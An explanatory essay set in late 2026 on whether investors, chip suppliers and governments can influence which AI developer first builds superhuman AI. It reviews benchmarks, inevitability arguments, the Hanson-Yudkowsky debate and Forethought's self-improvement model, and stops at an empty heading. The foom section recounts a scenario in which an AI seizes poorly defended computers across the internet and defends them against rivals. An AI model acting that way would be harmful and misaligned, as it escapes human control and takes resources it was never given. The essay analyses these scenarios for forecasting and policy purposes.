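# Whether human institutions can influence which AI system first becomes superhuman

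## What the question asks

Several companies in the United States and China are building AI systems that become more capable with each release. If progress continues, one of these companies may be the first to own a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The question is whether human institutions can influence which system that will be. These institutions are investors, competing firms, chip suppliers, regulators and governments that negotiate with one another. Some writers doubt that they can, either because they expect such a system to arrive whatever people do, or because they expect a system that improves itself to get so far ahead that earlier advantages in money or chips won't matter.

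In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American developers: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 4 Neon). China's best model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on a widely used index of AI ability, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware). DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Xiaomi rank behind Moonshot and are part of what *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes as a rotating cast of dozens.

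### The threshold, and who counts as first

The capability threshold is the point at which an AI system exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Older texts call such a system "transhuman", but the usual word now is "superintelligence". *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, in Scientific American, defines that word in almost the same terms. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means a less capable system. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, defines it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He judges Fable 5.2 "almost" there by that standard.

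No released model has crossed the higher threshold. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of their successors and four other models. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, which is that of a competent professional and well below the best humans.

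The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems existing at a given time, released or not, and developers often hold back their strongest systems. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI briefed officials in Washington on its Astra model while the public was still using GPT-5.6, according to Axios in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. A company could cross the threshold with a model that only its own staff can use, and outsiders might learn of it months later. The first superhuman system and the first one that outsiders can check may therefore belong to different companies.

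Even if every system were known, it would be hard to pick the first superhuman one, because abilities are uneven. Three tests in November 2026 had three different leaders. Fable 5.2 came first on Artificial Analysis's general index. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found it poor at software engineering. Gemini 4 Neon, third on the general index, came first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, a result Google reported in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The previous generation was also uneven. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall on Epoch's index, by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

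A model's score also depends on how people run it. Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the general index at its maximum setting, but the top models tie at 62 one step lower. The surrounding software, which lets a model open files and use tools, can matter even more. Google reports that Neon scored 12.8% on a programming test called SWE-sweep with a minimal version of that software and 39.0% with Google's own. So whether a model passes the threshold might depend on which company's software it runs in. Models also differ in cost. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), found Neon and Fable 5.2 about equally good as coding agents, but Neon cost $6.86 a task and Fable cost $15.47. If two systems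 are equally able and one costs half as much to run, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same budget, an advantage that a ranking by score leaves out.

The margins are also thin. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 at 166. Lee had given Fable 5.1's score as 164, so Epoch's figure for a single model had shifted by two points, as much as the gap between the two leaders in Lee's comparison. With rivals this close and the order at the top changing repeatedly, several systems could become superhuman within weeks of one another, and which one counted as first would depend on the choice of tests. The question of which was first has a clear answer only if one developer leads by more than the measurement error. Whether a lead of a few weeks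 would matter depends on how fast the leader's system can improve once AI does the research.

### Self-improvement and compute

The idea that machines might take over their own development goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument from there is short:

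- Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at designing machines than any human.
- It could build a machine better than itself, which could build a better one again, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers still treats Good's passage as the basic argument on the subject.

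Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but the improvement could be large or small, and the next design could take a week or a decade. A series of ever smaller and slower improvements would fit Good's premises but would not look much like an explosion. Good's machine is also above the capability threshold, since it must *far* surpass humans at *all* intellectual activities.

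Self-improvement here means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. This is narrower than learning. Scientific American illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that played the board game Go against itself millions of times and within days surpassed the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. The example is incomplete because getting much better at Go did not make AlphaGo Zero any better at designing Go programs, so its progress never fed back into the work of Google's researchers.

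Today's systems contribute to that work. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the stage AI had reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". The following year Axios reported that AI was beginning to automate research, while humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Self-improvement therefore comes in degrees, and it can begin well before any system crosses the threshold. A model that is excellent at machine-learning research would speed up the development of its successor even if it were mediocre at law.

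That research needs chips as well as ideas. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. A single advanced chip, Nvidia's Rubin R200, can perform up to 50 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second when running a model, according to Tom's Hardware, and large developers use many such chips. Supply is still short. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the volume of advanced chips and memory now limits computing power, and that China's abundant cheap electricity cannot make up for a lack of them.

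A developer has to divide its compute among uses that include pre-training, post-training and serving customers. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

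Experimental compute is the computing power a developer uses to test research ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. It needs its own term because researchers can't tell whether a proposed training method works until they train one model with it and another without it and compare the two. Qian reports that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to experiment, which also makes it harder for those companies to recruit. The same constraint could apply to AI systems that do research. A system that produced a thousand promising ideas a day would gain little from most of them if its owner had only enough chips to test ten. One of the main disagreements among forecasts of self-improvement is how far a cleverer researcher, human or artificial, can get by with fewer experiments.

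### Four things an institution might change

"Influencing the outcome" can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

An institution might change *whether* any system crosses the threshold. This is the most demanding of the four, because the institution would have to keep every capable developer in every country below the threshold permanently. A ban that expires, or that one country ignores, changes only when the threshold is first crossed or which system crosses it first.

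Institutions might change *when* an AI system first becomes superhuman. More investment brings the date forward, and a shortage of chips or a compulsory waiting period pushes it back. Changing the date is much easier than influencing which system is first, and almost any large AI policy will do so to some extent, even if nobody intends it to.

An institution generally has to affect developers unequally to change *which organisation* reaches superhuman AI first. For example, an investor might fund one company and not its rival, or a government might deny chips to one country's firms. A rule that delays every developer by the same amount does not change the order.

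Finally, it might change *what kind of system* becomes superhuman first, including its goals and the safeguards around it. These can vary even if the developer and the date stay the same. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is on general sale, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Goals are more fundamental than such safeguards because they govern what a system does when nobody is restricting it.

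A delay can change when the first system crosses the threshold without changing which company builds it or what kind of system it is. Suppose that an American developer is on course to cross in March 2030 and a Chinese rival in November. The US government orders the American company to wait three months before its last training run, but asks for no change to the system itself. The company now crosses in June, still first and with the same kind of system. A nine-month wait would have delayed the American company until December, and the Chinese company would have come first.

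The example assumes that the follower keeps its own pace when the leader slows down, which may be wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Followers train models on the outputs of stronger ones, copy methods that the leader has already shown to work, and pick up leaked ideas. When the leader slows down, followers have less to copy, so they slow down too. A deliberate American slowdown could therefore delay the first superhuman system without changing who builds it, even if the delay were longer than the lead appears to be. Because nobody has yet tried such a policy, the estimate shows that this could happen but is weaker evidence that it would.

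Which company builds the first superhuman system and what kind of system it builds can also vary independently. If two companies would train nearly identical systems under the same rules, swapping one for the other changes who owns the system but has little effect on how it behaves. Someone worried about the concentration of power will care a great deal about that swap, while someone worried about a system escaping human control may care more about a safeguard that both companies adopt.

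### Influence before the threshold and after it

The claim that institutions cannot affect which AI system first becomes superhuman is easy to confuse with the claim that they cannot affect what a system does once it is superhuman. People who accept the second claim sometimes come to accept the first as well, as though losing control later meant having none now.

People can influence a superintelligence before it is built even if no one can control it afterwards. Their earlier decisions matter more if they can't correct them later, just as the wording of a will matters because its writer can't change it after death. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence may become unstoppably powerful and that its designers would specify its original motivations, so it is crucial that they make those motivations human-friendly. Even Vinge (1993),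 who thought that no government could prevent the singularity, held in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people were free to set its initial conditions.

The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can study how money, chips and rules affect AI developers today, because the companies exist and the policies have had measurable effects. Claims about human control over a system beyond the threshold rest on argument and on extrapolation from weaker systems, because nobody can observe one.

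Institutions could lose their influence over which AI system is first before any system becomes superhuman, which favours the sceptics. If AI systems take over most AI research while they still trail the best humans at other work, one developer might then pull so far ahead that later money or chips could not change the outcome. In that case, an institution that wanted to affect the order would have to act before AI research was automated.

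## Two arguments that institutions make no difference

People who doubt that institutions can influence which AI system first becomes superhuman usually rely on one of two arguments. The first is that so many people want such a system that somebody will build it whatever any government or company does. The second is that a single project will improve itself so fast that it overtakes everyone, and nobody's earlier lead in money or chips will matter. Evidence for one argument tends to weaken the other, because the first requires many capable rivals, any of which could build the system if the others stopped, while the second requires one project to leave its rivals far behind.

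### Somebody will build it anyway

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the inevitability argument its classic form in 1993. Every advance in automation, he wrote, brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought work towards superhuman machines would go on even if every government understood and was terrified of the danger. He argued that somebody will build such machines if they are possible, but allowed that they might be impossible, for instance if brains are much more powerful computers than most researchers supposed.

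If Vinge is right that a country that bans the technology hands it to another country, then the ban changes who builds it. His premise may well show that laws can't stop the singularity, his term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over as the driver of progress. But it also implies that laws can affect who gets there first. The country that passed the ban won't like the result, which is a reason to write a different law.

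Vinge's essay also makes an argument from competition that is harder to answer. He expected that any safety rules strict enough to work would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. Institutions might then affect who wins without affecting what sort of system wins. The strength of this argument depends largely on how much the rules reduce ability. Today's safeguards don't seem to reduce it much, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has strong ones against misuse and still leads Artificial Analysis's general index. But a rule against helping with cyberattacks demands little compared with rules that must constrain a system cleverer than the people who wrote them, and nobody knows how much ability those would take away.

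Vinge compared people's freedom to set the initial conditions to starting an avalanche, and added that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. This worry differs from inevitability, because a small action can have a large effect even if no one knows how to direct it.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, make a more sweeping version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will invent much the same things, in a similar order and by similar means, whatever they choose. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and they hold that people discover these dependencies rather than design them. They are writing about the automation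 of all jobs, but the argument also applies to a system past the capability threshold, because it could do nearly all cognitive work.

Much of their evidence comes from simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same electrolytic process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that the discoveries needing explanation were those made only once. Barnett and colleagues see the pattern in AI too. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first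 existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

They also look at civilisations that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, the concept of zero, currency, monarchs, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

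Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at. Luke Drago, a co-founder of another AI start-up, Workshop Labs, disputes this example in *Technocalvinism* (2025). His title likens their essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no draught animals, but people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. The Maya built a raised, paved road more than sixty miles long but did not use carts on it.

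A determinist could reply that wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico. Drago objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, since any technology a society lacks then counts as merely late. He is right, but I would not treat the Aztec case as strong evidence for or against determinism.

The Aztec case has little bearing on how quickly a technology spreads among rivals who watch each other, because no Aztec engineer saw a Spanish cart before 1519. The companies building AI today read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products.

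Bans are more relevant evidence. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and its controls collapsed within five years. Human cloning is harder for their argument to explain, because it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They answer that cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, so people have given up little so far by not pursuing it. Their conclusion is weaker than their title. They say people may be able to delay or regulate a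 technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but can't forgo it.

Drago sees this as a retreat from the claim that technologies appear almost by themselves once the conditions are right. He also uses the energy example against Barnett and colleagues, since renewable energy became a competitive substitute for fossil fuels only after governments and investors spent decades making it one. They could answer that energy is an exception they already allow, as a field with many substitutes. But whether a technology has a good substitute depends partly on what people chose to fund, so funding can change which technologies the exception covers.

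Kulveit makes a more general objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He grants that humanity is badly coordinated at present, but it might become better at acting together, and a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Barnett and colleagues extrapolate from a past in which no such civilisation existed. This is a fair point about what could happen, but it gives no reason to expect better coordination before superhuman AI arrives.

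The discussion under Kulveit's post also included an example of a ban that worked. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for at least three centuries after trade along the Silk Road began, despite enormous rewards for stealing it. AI is like encryption in some respects, since a clever algorithm can be sent by email, and like silk in others, since a factory for advanced chips cannot. Another commenter wrote that delaying superintelligence by one generation, as has happened with cloning, might be very useful. Barnett and colleagues treat a generation as too short to count because they are asking whether a technology ever arrives, but it is a very long time if the question is when the technology arrives or who has it first.

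### What simultaneous invention leaves open

The technology writer Kevin Kelly also believes that inventions are inevitable, but not their details. In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) he argues that the electric light bulb was bound to appear, since historians have listed 23 people who invented one before Thomas Edison. He thinks Edison's particular bulb, with its filament of carbonised bamboo, was not inevitable, because such details depend on luck, the inventor's personality, the local culture and the source of the money.

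Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who pooled several lists of simultaneous discoveries, 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many independent discoverers each had. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Kelly takes this as a sign that who discovers what is largely random.

The same distribution also poses a problem for determinists. If a possible discovery has μ independent discoverers on average within some period, the chance that nobody makes it in that period is e^(−μ). That chance is 37% with an average of one discoverer and below 1% with an average of five. An invention is therefore close to inevitable only when several capable groups are trying independently, and institutions have some influence over how many groups try. Frontier AI has several such groups in two countries,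 which favours the determinists. But the groups are not fully independent, because they compete for the same scarce chips. A shortage could slow all of them at once, which the formula doesn't allow for.

If Bell had fallen ill in early 1876, the world would still have had telephones, but Gray might well have had the patent. The two accounts differ on the order of filing. Barnett and colleagues say that the patent office recorded Bell's application fifth that day and Gray's papers thirty-ninth, while Kelly puts Gray three hours ahead. According to Kelly, Gray then dropped his claim because his attorney thought the telephone didn't deserve serious attention. Antonio Meucci, who had patented a similar device years before, lost his rights in 1874 partly because he was too poor to renew them. A richer Meucci or a better lawyer for Gray could have changed who held the patent without affecting the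 telephone's arrival.

Close finishes like this seem to be common. Kelly cites a study by Adam Jaffe of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. In 45% of them, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70%, within a year. Disputes over-represent close races, but in most of these, delaying only the leader by a year would have reversed the order. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible, and delaying just one competitor can be enough to change who wins. The closer together rival inventors are, the better the evidence that the invention was coming anyway, and the less it takes to change their order.

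But a race that small events can decide may still be hard to steer. If a few hours or a lawyer's mood decides the winner, an investor or regulator who wants a particular developer to win may help it and still see it lose through bad luck. Institutions can be more confident of affecting the outcome when they make a large and lasting difference to what one competitor can do. Kelly's best example of this comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear scientists apart. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, independently worked out the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a chain reaction. Four of the teams mostly treated it as theory, while only two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to make a bomb.

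The formula was as close to inevitable as a discovery can be, but it did not determine which country had the bomb first. That depended on what each team and its government did with the formula. Drago gives a similar account of AI. Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars pledged by donors who expected no return. Other companies could also buy the chips that existed in 2020, so the chips don't explain why OpenAI was the company that trained GPT-4. Its donors are at least part of the explanation, though nobody can test what would have happened without them.

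Some people accept the determinists' main claim but not their conclusion. *Human agency at stake*, another LessWrong essay, agrees that automation is inevitable but holds that people still choose where to use it, how fast and for whose benefit. A commenter on Kulveit's post made a similar point by saying that a car going sixty miles an hour will certainly stop, but its passengers would rather it braked than hit a wall.

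### One project outruns the world

The second argument had its fullest airing in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts together with a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky expected a local leap, meaning that one project pulls far ahead of the whole world in a short time through self-improvement. He called this "foom", and by a short time he meant weeks or hours. His case can be set out in five steps:

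1. What separates weak AI from superhuman AI is mostly a small number of missing ideas.
2. A small team could find those ideas and would not need much computing power to use them.
3. Once the system understands AI research as well as its makers do, it can improve itself, and each improvement helps it to find the next.
4. The improvements stay inside the project, because other AI systems differ too much in design to use them.
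5. By the time anyone else reacts, the system is so capable that its rivals' money and hardware no longer count for much.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, gathers the passages behind most of these steps. Yudkowsky thought about ten insights were missing, of which perhaps only one or two were really important. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. He based this partly on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributed most of the gap in ability to better algorithms. If evolution had crossed that gap with a few design changes, programmers might do the same.

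Yudkowsky argued for the third step in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Human researchers improve computers without improving their own brains in the process. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thought gets better at making further improvements, much as an investor who puts bond interest into more bonds earns more interest. Yudkowsky thought that such a process would either peter out quickly or explode, and that steady progress at a speed humans could follow would require an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns. Readers objected at once. One pointed out that compound growth can happen at any rate, so the argument proves nothing until somebody estimates the rate. Another noted that an AI must test its ideas against the world, and that some tests need equipment on the scale of a particle collider. A third expected humans to do all the early work of improvement, possibly for many years, which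 would keep the AI's progress at a human pace for at least that long.

The fourth step makes the leap *local*. In 2008 every AI project had its own architecture, and Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs of the same design would form concepts that were in effect written in different languages, so an improvement to one would be very hard to sell to another. For the last step, he imagined a system that could quickly develop technologies that would take humans decades. He also suggested that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and defend them against other AIs. Wealth would stop mattering because the system could take or invent what its rivals had to buy.

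Even if all five steps are correct, they don't quite show that institutions have no influence, because somebody has to pay the small team. In 2006 Yudkowsky's own organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, was asking for donations to build a self-improving AI, which would have made little sense if money could not affect who succeeded. But the five steps would make this influence almost impossible to direct. An outsider would have to know which of many obscure projects was about to have the right idea, and a regulator would be looking for a single computer in a basement.

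### Many hands and shared improvements

Hanson imagined a business plan for a company called UberTool, which would pick a set of tools useful for improving one another, keep the improvements to itself, and continue until it could take over most industries. He asked what would make this plan believable to an investor. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team had the right idea decades early, and in 1968 it showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed.

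Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved Engelbart's project. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users because no single group can produce them all. He expected AI to develop the same way. Architectures that were very different at first would converge, companies would copy what worked, and the whole economy would speed up together without any one project outgrowing it.

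Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. In his view, the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse helped Engelbart's engineers work faster but did not make them cleverer, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning becomes a better engineer. This difference is real, and the Engelbart case can't settle how much it matters. The case does show that being first with the right idea for self-improving tools is not enough.

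In the exchange, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field is ahead of the rest. Large differences in resources widen the gap, as does a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on the same suppliers narrow it. Legal barriers to sharing can widen it, and antitrust enforcement can limit it. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added others, including binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture. Both therefore accepted that laws and agreements could affect the gap, though they disagreed about how large it would be.

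### How the predictions have fared

The 2023 review concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but allowed that a reader who weighed the topics differently might call it a draw. The clearest result concerns computing power. Modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system trained on graphics chips, which made a much larger network possible. One commenter on the review estimated that better algorithms made training about 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Hanson had written that AI advances when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, whereas Yudkowsky had expected hardware to matter little.

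Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One argued that a time traveller would have sped up AI more by taking the transformer paper back to 2008 than by taking a warehouse of modern chips. That may be true, and it would show that ideas matter a great deal, but it would not support the claim about the desktop computer. In 2026 the companies at the frontier are still those with the most money and chips, contrary to the second step of the argument.

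The evidence on sharing is more mixed. The review sided with Hanson because AI developers have converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so an improvement made for language often helps with images or speech too. Several commenters thought this gave Hanson too much credit. Companies usually train a new large model from scratch, and merging two models by averaging their internal values works only if they started from the same point and shared their early training. So Yudkowsky was partly right that moving thoughts directly from one AI to another is difficult. For the order of arrival, however, it's enough that a follower can benefit from the leader's progress by any route, and hobbyists were already training small models on text from GPT-4 when the review appeared. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would fall about twice as far behind if they could not follow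 American ones so closely also suggests that followers benefit from the leader's progress.

Yudkowsky did better on other questions. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts about the world into a computer by hand, which achieved very little. He also thought simulations of scanned human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before AI than after it, and there is no sign of them. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had also done clearly better on the generality of AI systems, since a single model can now write software, poetry and proofs. The reviewer was less sure that Yudkowsky had clearly predicted this. Generality matters for the local leap because a system that is good at many kinds of thinking is more likely to be good at AI research.

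The record counts most heavily against the idea that a small team would make the leap, and is less informative about whether a sudden leap will happen. Yudkowsky had joined the small team and the sudden leap together, but a very large company could also make a sudden jump after years of expensive, gradual progress. He said in the debate that he couldn't rule out a leap by a large agency that had used huge amounts of hardware from the start, though he found it hard to analyse.

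### When AI does the research

All this evidence comes from a period in which humans did most of the thinking. Hanson's small insights came from thousands of engineers who changed jobs, published papers and talked to each other. If AI systems inside one company produce the insights instead, some of these ways of sharing them may disappear. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said that recent progress had needed enormous compute because of the researchers' limited intelligence, not anything basic in computer science. If so, a cleverer researcher would need fewer chips, an AI might become that researcher, and his forecast could still be right. The growth of large models can't refute this explanation, because it shows only what human researchers needed.

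This is also why some people who know the record well remain undecided. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Hanson's side of the argument passed to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects gradual change. Even he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes takes up the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team's unimpressive system becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. There are exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, but several of the world's richest companies weren't searching for that idea.

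If a basement project can still leap ahead of everyone, controls on large data centres would not affect it, and funding a favoured company would achieve little. If the leap requires a large stock of chips from the start, only a few developers could make it, and investors, chip suppliers and governments already influence which ones. A fast leap would then make these institutions' earlier decisions matter more, because the companies left behind would have no time to catch up.

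## Whether AI can improve itself without more computing power

Whoever makes, sells or rations chips can still help one developer and hinder another while AI does the research, as long as a self-improving system needs more chips at every step. That influence fades if the system can keep improving on the chips its owner already has, because the leader would go on advancing even if a government stopped every new delivery. This kind of self-improvement, which comes only from better algorithms, data and training methods, is called the software feedback loop.

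Software can improve while the hardware stays the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train the same small language model as fast as possible on standardised machines. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. But humans found nearly all of those improvements, and an experiment that lasts minutes is easy to repeat. A software feedback loop needs AI systems to find the improvements, and the improvements have to carry over to models that cost far more to train. Each round must also help the next enough to make up for the remaining ideas being harder to find.

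### The Forethought model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how quickly and how far AI could improve itself without more computing power. Its calculation starts on the day a developer can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the developer 900 times as much thinking. It assumes that from then on the chips stay the same and nobody pauses to check the results.

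Two inputs produce better software: cognitive labour (L), which is the thinking that goes into research, and experimental compute (C). With S for the level of software, and leaving out some constants, the rate of improvement is

dS/dt = a · [L^α · C^(1−α)]^λ · S^(1−β)

The exponents have the following meanings:

- α is the weight of thinking in research, and 1 − α is the weight of experimental compute.
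- λ is below 1 when researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts.
- β is above 0 because good ideas get harder to find as software improves.

The loop comes from the further assumption that L grows in proportion to S. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

Each time software doubles, the extra thinking multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα), while the growing difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^β. The returns parameter r is the ratio λα/β. It is also the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Forethought writes p for λα and derives that each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

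For example, if p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, the multiplier is 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, so each doubling takes roughly 3% less time than the last. If r is instead 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.053 and each doubling takes 5% longer. These differences compound. After ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times better, the next doubling takes 71% as long as the first if r is 1.2, and 168% as long if r is 0.8.

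The rule can't hold forever when r is above 1. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes it improve eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about eleven days. With r fixed at 1.2, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eleven months. To avoid this, Forethought sets an upper limit on how good software can get and lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If the limit is a million times better than the starting point, progress stops accelerating after a tenfold improvement, though it is still very fast then.

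Forethought is unsure of all these values and gives ranges for them:

- The initial speed-up in software progress lies between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
- r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches the limit.

The speed-up estimate draws partly on guesses from five AI researchers, who said the 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress as a whole 2 to 20 times faster. The formula gives 900^0.3, or about 7.7, which is within that range. The speed-up is much smaller than the increase in thinking because researchers get in each other's way and the number of experiments does not rise with the number of researchers.

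After running the model many times with values from these ranges, Forethought put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. A "year of progress" here includes gains from growing compute, which Forethought assumes are half of the total, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement. An eightfold speed-up that held steady for a year would deliver eight years' worth, or four years of overall progress. The 60% figure therefore depends more on the initial jump than on further acceleration from the feedback loop. At the median speed-up, ten years of progress in one year would require sustained acceleration.

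Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in its specific numbers. Estimating the distance to the upper limit involves a lot of guesswork. The model extrapolates broad trends without representing how an AI would improve software, so it can't predict a new kind of AI or a dead end. It also leaves out growth in compute, so its results are conservative if developers keep buying chips.

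In the model, a developer with more chips has an advantage even when the loop runs without new ones. Suppose α is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, so p is 0.3. A developer with twice the experimental compute would then improve its software about 23% faster at any given software level, and about 52% faster if it could also run twice as many AI researchers. Past chip allocations would therefore still affect competition between two developers after new deliveries stopped.

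### Whether thinking can replace experiments

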